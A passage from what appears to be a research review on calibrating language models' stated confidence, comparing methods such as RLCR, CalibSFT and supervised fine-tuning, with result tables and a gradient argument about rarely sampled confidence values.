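The gains carried over to new subjects but were again smaller than on HotpotQA. Qwen2.5-7B remained badly overconfident even on the kind of question it had trained on, so a correct scoring rule doesn't guarantee a calibrated model.

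The assistants were trained only on percentages, but they also got better at choosing between "high", "medium" and "low" confidence. Averaged over all five sets, the AUROC for these labels rose from 0.52–0.57 to 0.63–0.66.

In the more natural test, the Llama assistant expressed its uncertainty in its own words, with phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken", and GPT-4o estimated how confident each answer sounded. The ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.16 on HotpotQA but only from 0.17 to 0.14 on the four other sets, and it rose on the reasoning questions. The average AUROC over all five sets rose from 0.62 to 0.68.

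So some of the improvement carries over from numbers to prose. But the prompt asked for uncertainty, and another model judged the wording. The experiment doesn't show whether the assistant hedges better when a user simply asks a question, or whether human readers would notice the difference.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) changes the wording of answers without retraining the model. It estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that estimate using questions with known answers, and looks up hedges that convey the corrected level of confidence. Another language model then rewrites the answer with those hedges. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on questions like those used for the correction. The method can't show where the original wording came from, since the answering model is unchanged.

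### Confidence values that a model rarely tries

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes, so a model that never states low confidence cannot learn when to state it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that this limits methods such as RLCR. They had Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B answer mathematics problems ten times each. All three mostly stated one of a few high confidence values, even after wrong answers, and fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 0.5.

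Suppose the model chooses confidence value *i* with probability *π<sub>i</sub>*, and this value earns an expected reward of *u<sub>i</sub>*. The average reward is *J*. Training adjusts the model's preference for that value, *η<sub>i</sub>*, in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Training adjusts a confidence value only slightly if the model rarely states it, even if the value is a good one. For example, an answer might have a 30% chance of being right, and the model might be able to state only 95% or 30%. The gradient towards 30% is 0.106 if the model chooses it half the time, but 0.004, about 25 times smaller, if the model chooses it one time in a hundred. Sampling makes this worse. In the second case, if training draws eight responses to the question, there is a 92% chance that none of them will include the 30% value.

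The remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a confidence target halfway between the share of right answers and that response's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 20 of the 50 are right, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, so the average over all 50 is still 0.4. They then choose training examples so that every target value appears equally often. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't learn to produce bad solutions.

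Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and also tested it on other subjects, mainly trivia and reading comprehension.

| Training | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Other subjects: ECE | Other subjects: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released assistant) | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

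The combination was best on every measure. CalibSFT also improved the ECE and AUROC of four other reinforcement learning methods, both in mathematics and in other subjects. Outside mathematics, CalibSFT on its own lowered the ratings to a more suitable level and cut the ECE by almost half, but it worsened discrimination, making the ratings less useful for picking out wrong answers.

CalibSFT also helped with verbal labels. But the authors trained a separate model for each format, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model that learned percentages would use words better.

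The obstacle they describe is real but not absolute. RLCR alone raised AUROC in mathematics from 0.72 to 0.82. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, it reduced ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03, even though the base model also gave very high confidence ratings before training. The gradient of ConfTuner's loss is also scaled by the probability of each confidence value, yet 2,000 examples were enough to correct the Llama assistant on HotpotQA. ConfTuner calculates its loss over all 101 values at once, so rare values may be a problem mainly when training depends on sampling them.

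All three of the models that Wang and colleagues started with were assistants that had already been through post-training. Their high original ratings could therefore come from human text, example answers, earlier rewards or any mixture of these. Wang and colleagues call the models "base models" and the ratings a "confidence prior", but these terms are not evidence that the high values came from pretraining.

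A warm-up can also reduce accuracy. In a version of RLCR for mathematics, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model. This lowered the ECE on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 51% to 44%. CalibSFT avoided this loss, perhaps because its examples came from the model itself.

### The same data with different training methods

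If the training method causes overconfidence, models trained on the same data with different methods should differ in calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* made this comparison with copies of Qwen3-4B, using 35,000 examples from seven tasks. It measured token probabilities, either of the answer options or of "Yes" when the model judged its own answer.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
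| None (released assistant) | 78% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 81% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly gave the best calibration, as expected from the theory of log loss. According to the abstract, reinforcement learning and DPO "degraded confidence reliability", but the ECE fell slightly with both, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. The released assistant had already had reinforcement learning, so its calibration had less room to get worse. The experiment is therefore better evidence that more training of this kind doesn't restore calibration than that such training harms it.

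After reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities were too extreme in both directions, so "overconfident" does not fully describe these models. The model gave almost no chance of being right to a group of TriviaQA answers that were right 44% of the time, and practically 100% to another group that was right 79% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, the corresponding groups had confidence of 46% with accuracy of 44%, and confidence of 78% with accuracy of 81%.

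The reward gave 1 point for a correct response and 0 otherwise, so unlike RLCR's, it did not score the model's confidence. The result therefore doesn't mean reinforcement learning must be worse for calibration than supervised training. The test questions also came from the same seven tasks as the training data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the supervised model would stay calibrated on new tasks.

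*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) adjusts an assistant's confidence to match that of a base model, since base models are well calibrated. The method doesn't require knowing which answers are right. When the two models give different answers to a question, the base model's confidence in its own answer isn't a good guide to the assistant's, so the method limits the influence of those questions. On questions from a medical exam, it lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 0.21 to 0.07.

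This is hard to reconcile with the idea that human text makes token probabilities overconfident, because the method used a model trained only on text as the standard for correction. But the base model in the GPT-4o test was Google's Gemma 3 12B, so the method did not recover something that GPT-4o had lost in post-training. The work also does not test whether base models are a good standard for the percentages or wording that models use to express confidence.

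### Why a successful correction doesn't identify the cause

Suppose two models state 90% confidence on questions that they get right 60% of the time. One learned this from writers who overstate their certainty, and the other from raters who like high numbers. Under RLCR, both would receive an average reward of 0.27 for stating 90% confidence and 0.36 for stating 60%, so training would push both towards 60%. If the training succeeded, the result would not show which model had learned from writers and which from raters.

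Some corrections involve no training. Moving an answer from the assistant's message to the user's lowers many models' ratings, even though what the models have learned stays the same.

Successful corrections are evidence against the explanation that models sound too sure only because they have no information about their own accuracy. If models had no such information, Lin and colleagues could not have got good results from 50 examples in a prompt, and four minutes of training would not have improved discrimination on subjects the assistants had not trained on. The corrections also show that a model's level of confidence can still change after pretraining and earlier post-training.

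But almost all of these methods also teach the model which of its own answers were right. It couldn't learn this from human text or from raters who can't check its answers. A correction could therefore work by adding information that every earlier stage lacked, without undoing anything those stages had taught.

Experiments that *create* overconfidence are better evidence about causes. The correctness reward raised a base model's stated confidence from about 93% to nearly 100%, which shows that such a reward can add to overconfidence. A comparable test for text would further train two copies of a model calibrated with RLCR, without ratings or rewards. One copy would train on ordinary human writing, and the other on the same writing after editors had matched its hedges to how often the claims were true. If stated confidence rose above accuracy only in the first copy, that would show that the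 way people write about certainty is a cause of overconfidence.
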